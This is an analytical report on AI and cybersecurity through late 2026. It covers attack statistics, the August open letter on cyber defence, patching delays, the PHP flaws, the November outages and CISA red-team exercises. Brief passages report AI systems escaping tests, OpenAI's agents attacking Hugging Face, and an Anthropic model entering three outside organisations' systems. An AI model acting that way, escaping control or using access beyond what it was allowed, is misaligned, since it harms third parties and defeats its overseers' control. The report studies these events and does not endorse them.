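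OpenAI also restricts who can use its most capable models. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, would at first go only to a small number of approved customers. Checking people before they get access avoids having to detect malicious users afterwards. But OpenAI doesn't expect this to work indefinitely. In its April plan, it calls its lead in these abilities temporary and says cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide.

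### The Taiwanese figures on DeepSeek

On 24 August 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing TeamT5, that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware. The article doesn't give the number of attacks before or after, the dates compared, or TeamT5's definition of an attack.

The definition of an attack could easily change the result. If a group sends phishing emails to 50 people at one company, a researcher might count 50 attacks or one. If the group then uses that company's passwords to get into ten customers' systems, the total might rise by ten or not at all. AI makes it easier to send more emails and scan more systems, so the number of attempts could double while the number of successful break-ins stays the same.

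The evidence that Chinese groups use these models is much better. TeamT5 says scripts and logs it obtained in recent months show government-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploit code. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't always identify the model.

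Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a more autonomous case, an AI-run attack that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed on 13 August. Tenable lists seven such incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but some involved AI systems that escaped from tests rather than attacks by hackers.

None of this shows that AI caused the doubling. Bloomberg's article compares the groups' activity before and after they adopted AI, and other things may have changed in the same period. The Chinese government may have given them more staff or more targets. TeamT5 may also have become better at finding attacks, particularly if it was collecting the attackers' own logs. If the groups carried out 100 attacks in each of two years, and researchers found 20 in the first and 45 in the second, the number of known attacks would more than double with no increase in actual attacks.

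A comparison with similar groups that adopted AI later or not at all would be more convincing. If attacks rose soon after each group began using a model, and didn't rise among the others, AI would be the most likely explanation. Bloomberg's article reports no such comparison. The claim is still plausible, since hackers spend much of their time finding targets and writing exploits, and VAPOR PANDA's agents tried more than 200 organisations in 11 days. But it's unclear how much of the increase came from AI.

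Taiwan's official figures show how misleading the timing can be. The island's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure, from hospitals to banks, in 2025. Reuters' *China Averaged 2.63 Million Cyberattacks Per Day Says Taiwan* (2026) reports that this was 6% more than in 2024 and 113% more than in 2023, which implies about 2.5 million attacks a day in 2024 and 1.2 million in 2023. The count therefore doubled in 2024, before DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, and hardly rose the following year.

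The bureau and TeamT5 were probably counting very different things, so the official figures don't refute the claim about DeepSeek. The Washington Times (2026) calls the millions of events the bureau counted "infiltration attempts", and at that rate nearly all of them must be automated probes, which one person can send by the thousand with a script. TeamT5's figure may also cover 2026, which the bureau's doesn't.

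The Center for AI Safety put TeamT5's finding under a headline about hackers using AI to scale up attacks on critical infrastructure. It also wrote that the groups were "now able to launch" more than twice as many attacks, which implies that AI made the increase possible, although TeamT5's finding was a count of attacks. The National Security Bureau reported that Chinese hackers were probing industrial control systems in Taiwan, but didn't link this to DeepSeek. Bloomberg's article described attacks on companies and a think tank, but mentioned none on a water utility, a hospital or a power company.

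## The August 2026 open letter and the defences it asks for

On 27 August 2026, just over a week after US agencies warned about the scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, OpenAI published an open letter with more than 100 other signatories. *A call for collective action on cyber defense* begins, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, along with security firms such as CrowdStrike. Citigroup, Mastercard and Visa also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

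The signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, as models around the world improve. They say hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure behind the internet are at risk, but do not mention factories or power grids. They offer no figures or cases in support. Still, VAPOR PANDA's campaign against more than 200 organisations began about seven weeks later, so the forecast that attacks would spread has held up well, at least for espionage.

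The signatories want every organisation to treat its defences as urgently as an incident, with only critical business operations taking priority. They want operators to fix their worst weaknesses first and check the repairs without disrupting essential services. Operators that can't patch a system safely should use "compensating controls", which are other protections that keep attackers away from the flaw, such as a firewall rule. Security companies should test their products against the most capable models and give infrastructure operators hands-on help.

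The letter also asks governments to share intelligence about attacks, pay for the defence of services that lack staff or money, and get defensive AI to hospitals, water utilities and local authorities. It asks AI companies to provide access to their models, "significant funding" and training, and to make it possible to trace what an AI agent does and who is responsible for it. Axios noted that the signatories made no commitments of their own and set no deadlines.

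### Why defenders might gain first

The letter's optimism rests on a "defenders' window", a period in which AI helps defenders repair old weaknesses before attackers can make full use of AI themselves. Such a period is plausible because a software maker has its own source code and can search it for flaws before a product goes on sale. One patch can also protect every customer who installs it, and a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. If old software contains a limited number of serious flaws, defenders can work through them.

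AI companies can also give defenders a head start by restricting who may use their best models. Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* recounts that Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure the world's most critical software, in April 2026. Anthropic said then that Claude Mythos could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to models capable of hacking that the company doesn't offer to the public.

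Nobody knows how long the head start will last, and OpenAI calls its lead temporary. Vetting also favours organisations with staff to apply for access and use it. A water utility with six employees would gain mostly through its suppliers, if they had access and passed on the fixes.

### From a found flaw to an installed patch

A flaw remains dangerous until somebody finds it, then writes, tests and installs a patch. AI has greatly sped up the first step. NOVA, an autonomous system built by Unit 42, examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, or about 235 a day. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that 99.4% of the flaws were new and that nearly 40% were rated high or critical in severity.

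Developers then have to repair them. If each fix took two hours to write and check, the flaws NOVA found in two months would take 14 people a year to repair. Many open-source projects don't have that many people. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at creating patches as at exploiting flaws. Repairs will probably get faster as models improve, and Google already uses one system to both find and repair flaws.

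Testing is harder to automate. A program can check whether the old exploit still works against the patched software. Checking that the patch breaks nothing else is much harder, because every customer has a different mix of equipment, settings and old programs.

In October 2026, flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites, strained all four steps. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. This year the security start-up Calif developed working exploits with help from AI. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, said that Calif had discovered the flaws in August through Patch the Planet, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026).

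This is the best evidence so far for vetted access, because researchers with a restricted model found two critical flaws and reported them privately. It also suggests that any other bug developers once judged harmless could be dangerous, since an attacker with a good enough model can go back through public bug reports and try again to exploit the bugs they describe.

The researchers and the foundation kept the details secret while they got fixes to the largest web hosts, then released the patches publicly on 21 October. Krazit writes that the process broke down at the critical moment, while Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the public release, and says mass activity began shortly after it. Whittaker infers that some highly skilled attackers had either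 stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

Mass hacking did not follow at first, although many servers stayed unpatched. Most of the activity must therefore have failed or done little visible harm, and Whittaker points out that the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of damage doesn't settle that question, because the rush to patch may have prevented the damage.

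Installing the patch was awkward even on ordinary web servers, which can restart in minutes. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The big hosts had received the fix in advance, but small organisations running their own servers learned of it on the same day as the attackers.

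### Plants that cannot easily stop

John Gallagher of Viakoo, which secures industrial and other connected devices, accepts the letter's technical premise but does not share its optimism. He told SiliconANGLE that the pace of repair in critical infrastructure is "glacial". Operators have to negotiate a time for maintenance and coordinate devices and programs that depend on each other, and equipment that fails to restart can be very expensive.

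Suppose a chemical plant stops for maintenance twice a year. Researchers take 60 days to find a flaw in its controllers, and the manufacturer takes 30 to write a patch. The plant tests the patch for 14 days and then waits about 90 more for the next stop, for a total of 194 days. If AI can find the flaw and write the patch in three days combined, the total falls to 107.

That apparently large improvement doesn't shorten the most dangerous period, which starts when the manufacturer releases the patch. Attackers can then work backwards from the patch to the flaw, as exploit_agent did, and the plant is still exposed for 104 days. A programme that finds hundreds of flaws in industrial products could make such a plant less safe for a while, since each patch gives attackers something new to study. Leaving the flaws alone isn't safe either, because attackers with their own models may find them and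 tell nobody.

The US military has faced a similar choice. At the beginning of the war between Russia and Ukraine, officials struggled to decide whether they could safely interrupt systems for updates, Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz of US Strategic Command told Breaking Defense (2026). They first considered stopping all patching, but found they couldn't sustain that and eventually set up a team to review every authorised interruption. A water utility faces the same problem but doesn't have the staff for such a team.

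In May, security experts debated whether US federal agencies should have to install patches within days instead of weeks. Many thought that shorter deadlines alone were unlikely to speed up repairs and could sometimes slow them down, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), which summarises a report by Federal News Network.

The letter's single sentence on compensating controls is therefore more useful to a plant than its promises about finding flaws. For example, the firewall block that the agencies recommended for Siemens controllers also protects against undiscovered flaws. It requires no advanced AI, though a model could help an overworked technician find the exposed devices and write the firewall rules.

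### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, several large organisations in the United States had technical failures. Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA also had trouble within days. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

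Officials did connect one of them to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after the PHP alert some patched systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA (2026) described the failure as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts can be true, since installing patches is maintenance. The case is good evidence that a security patch can take down an important network, but the words "scheduled" and "routine" make it weaker evidence that haste was to blame.

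*Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) describes a broader claim by The Washington Sun, which relied on three anonymous sources. The newspaper reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages stemmed from attempts to fix weaknesses AI had found. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, well before the PHP patches came out. Hurried repairs of flaws found by AI are therefore unlikely to explain all the outages.

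Former security officials nevertheless warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if people aren't careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing computers as AI keeps finding serious flaws in their software. Clayton expects more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" (Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*).

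A cautious plant manager who remembers that November's outages could understandably make the mistake of still leaving flaws unpatched after attacks become more likely. Suppose one patch in 200 stops a pump for a day, and the chance that attackers use a particular flaw to do the same is one in 1,000. Leaving the flaw unpatched is the better choice. If AI agents make the attack ten times as likely, the chance rises to one in 100, and installing the patch becomes the better choice.

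### Two exercises by CISA

Defenders can also gain time by noticing intruders sooner. In the same week as the letter, CISA described simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure organisations. Its testers used similar methods against both and eventually gained full control of both networks. One organisation, a government body, learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it.

It had the tools to do so. Its security staff were receiving thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe than the genuine ones. They reviewed some alerts that the testers had set off, but couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did, and dismissed them. The testers read the staff's email to check whether anyone had spotted them. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the organisation had several security teams that couldn't see each other's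 systems, and no written procedure for raising an alarm.

The other organisation, a water and wastewater utility, did much better. After the testers broke into three of its computers by phishing, it isolated them within two, ten and twenty minutes. The testers then had to continue on the assumption that they were already inside. Later the utility blocked their attempt to reach its control network. In *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, attributes the difference to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget.

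The testers still got into every employee's email. The utility had stored passwords in readable text, and some accounts required no second proof of identity. But for a town's water supply, protecting the pumps matters more than protecting email.

Neither account mentions AI among the testers' methods, so the exercises don't show how the utility would fare against a team of agents, though its response times give some indication. Attackers need under 30 minutes to move from their first computer to another, according to THE Journal's roundup of industry research, and all three of the utility's responses were faster than that. But CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its annual threat report that the fastest criminal case of 2025 took 27 seconds, which is too fast for any person to respond.

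Two organisations are a very small sample, and a utility with its own security team is not typical. The invented town has nobody who could isolate a computer within twenty minutes at two in the morning. It would need an outside service to watch its network, and the money and hands-on help the letter requests would make the most difference there.

### How much attacks have grown

CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. That figure covers only groups that use AI, so it doesn't show that attacks overall nearly doubled. If such groups carried out 100 of every 2,000 attacks, an 89% increase would add 89 attacks and raise the total by less than 5%. The figure may also include attacks in which a group that sometimes uses AI didn't need it.

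Counts of all attacks can show slower growth. Taiwan's count of Chinese attacks on its key infrastructure, mostly automated probes, rose by only 6% in 2025. Neither figure covers the second half of 2026, when ARTEX spread, so slow growth in 2025 is weak evidence against the forecast the signatories made in August 2026.

The evidence on methods is firmer. THE Journal reports that phishing, stolen passwords, exposed services and badly configured systems remain the main risks. It also cites one set of findings in which 75% of completed investigations involved weaknesses in identities or access rights. This is encouraging for defenders who have time to use well-known protections.

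Familiar methods can do more damage when attackers use them faster. SiliconANGLE cites a CrowdStrike finding that attackers picked up 88% of newly published demonstration exploits within 48 hours in the first half of 2026. In announcing its August report on intrusions, CrowdStrike (2026) said that Chinese groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a demonstration exploit being published. The company sells protection against such attacks, but its figures agree with the trend that Google's Mandiant team has found in how quickly attackers exploit flaws.

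Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends heavily on who is defending. A company that runs its own software and can update it the same day probably gains more from AI than its attackers do. A plant that can install patches only twice a year gains much less, and may be worse off for some time.

### The critics and the companies' answer

Gallagher thought the letter's timing invited a cynical reading. He said an AI developer that releases ever more capable models while warning of disaster within months is "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". SiliconANGLE notes that most of the security vendors on the list already sell AI products, as does OpenAI.

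The companies had also just shown that they couldn't always control their own models. OpenAI's agents had taken more than 17,000 actions in their July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, and Meta reported something similar, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Hugging Face still signed the letter, although OpenAI had admitted the day before that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports.

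In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch, who directs the consumer group's work on AI policy, accused the companies of creating the danger, paying lobbyists to weaken rules against it and then asking the government for help. He argued that if the threat justifies urgent public action, it also justifies binding rules and independent oversight for the companies.

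Branch has found a real gap. The letter asks governments for money, coordination and wider access to AI, but not for binding rules on AI developers. It also doesn't ask the developers to delay a model until defenders have caught up. However, The Irish Times points out that some AI companies had recently called on governments to regulate them and slow the pace of development. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company can sincerely support one rule and lobby against another.

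OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Fox Business's request for comment, so the letter has to serve as their answer. Its signatories argue that hacking abilities are advancing worldwide and that "no single company should control the future". By this argument, if one developer held back, defenders would have weaker tools while attackers got another developer's model. DeepSeek and other open-weight models make this a serious argument. It supports giving defenders early access more strongly than it supports releasing a powerful model to everyone, including attackers.

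The critics' charge is also more about the companies' motives than their forecast. Banks and card companies signed too, and successful attacks cost them money. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, thought the signatories were admitting that AI changes the costs of attacking faster than most organisations can fix their old weaknesses. That would be true even if every signatory were acting out of self-interest.

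### What had happened by December

By early December 2026 there had been visible progress on several of the requests, but hardly any of it clearly resulted from the letter. Private disclosure had progressed the most. After the PHP patches, Calif used AI to help find a flaw in Java, another very widely used programming language. Oracle, which owns Java, issued an update, and on 17 November US authorities urged organisations to install it.

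Access to the best models has widened a little. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November for a small number of approved customers, which falls far short of the access for hospitals, water utilities and local authorities that the letter describes. Anthropic and the FBI have both shared intelligence, Anthropic by publishing technical traces of several attacks in September and the FBI by issuing its warning about ARTEX in November.

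Governments have begun to provide hands-on help on a small scale. Project Watershed 250, the Texas pilot for water utilities, started four days after the letter, but officials had been planning it since the previous year.

The request for "significant funding" is the hardest to check because the signatories never gave an amount. They did suggest that security companies measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. No such figures for hospitals or water utilities appear to be public.
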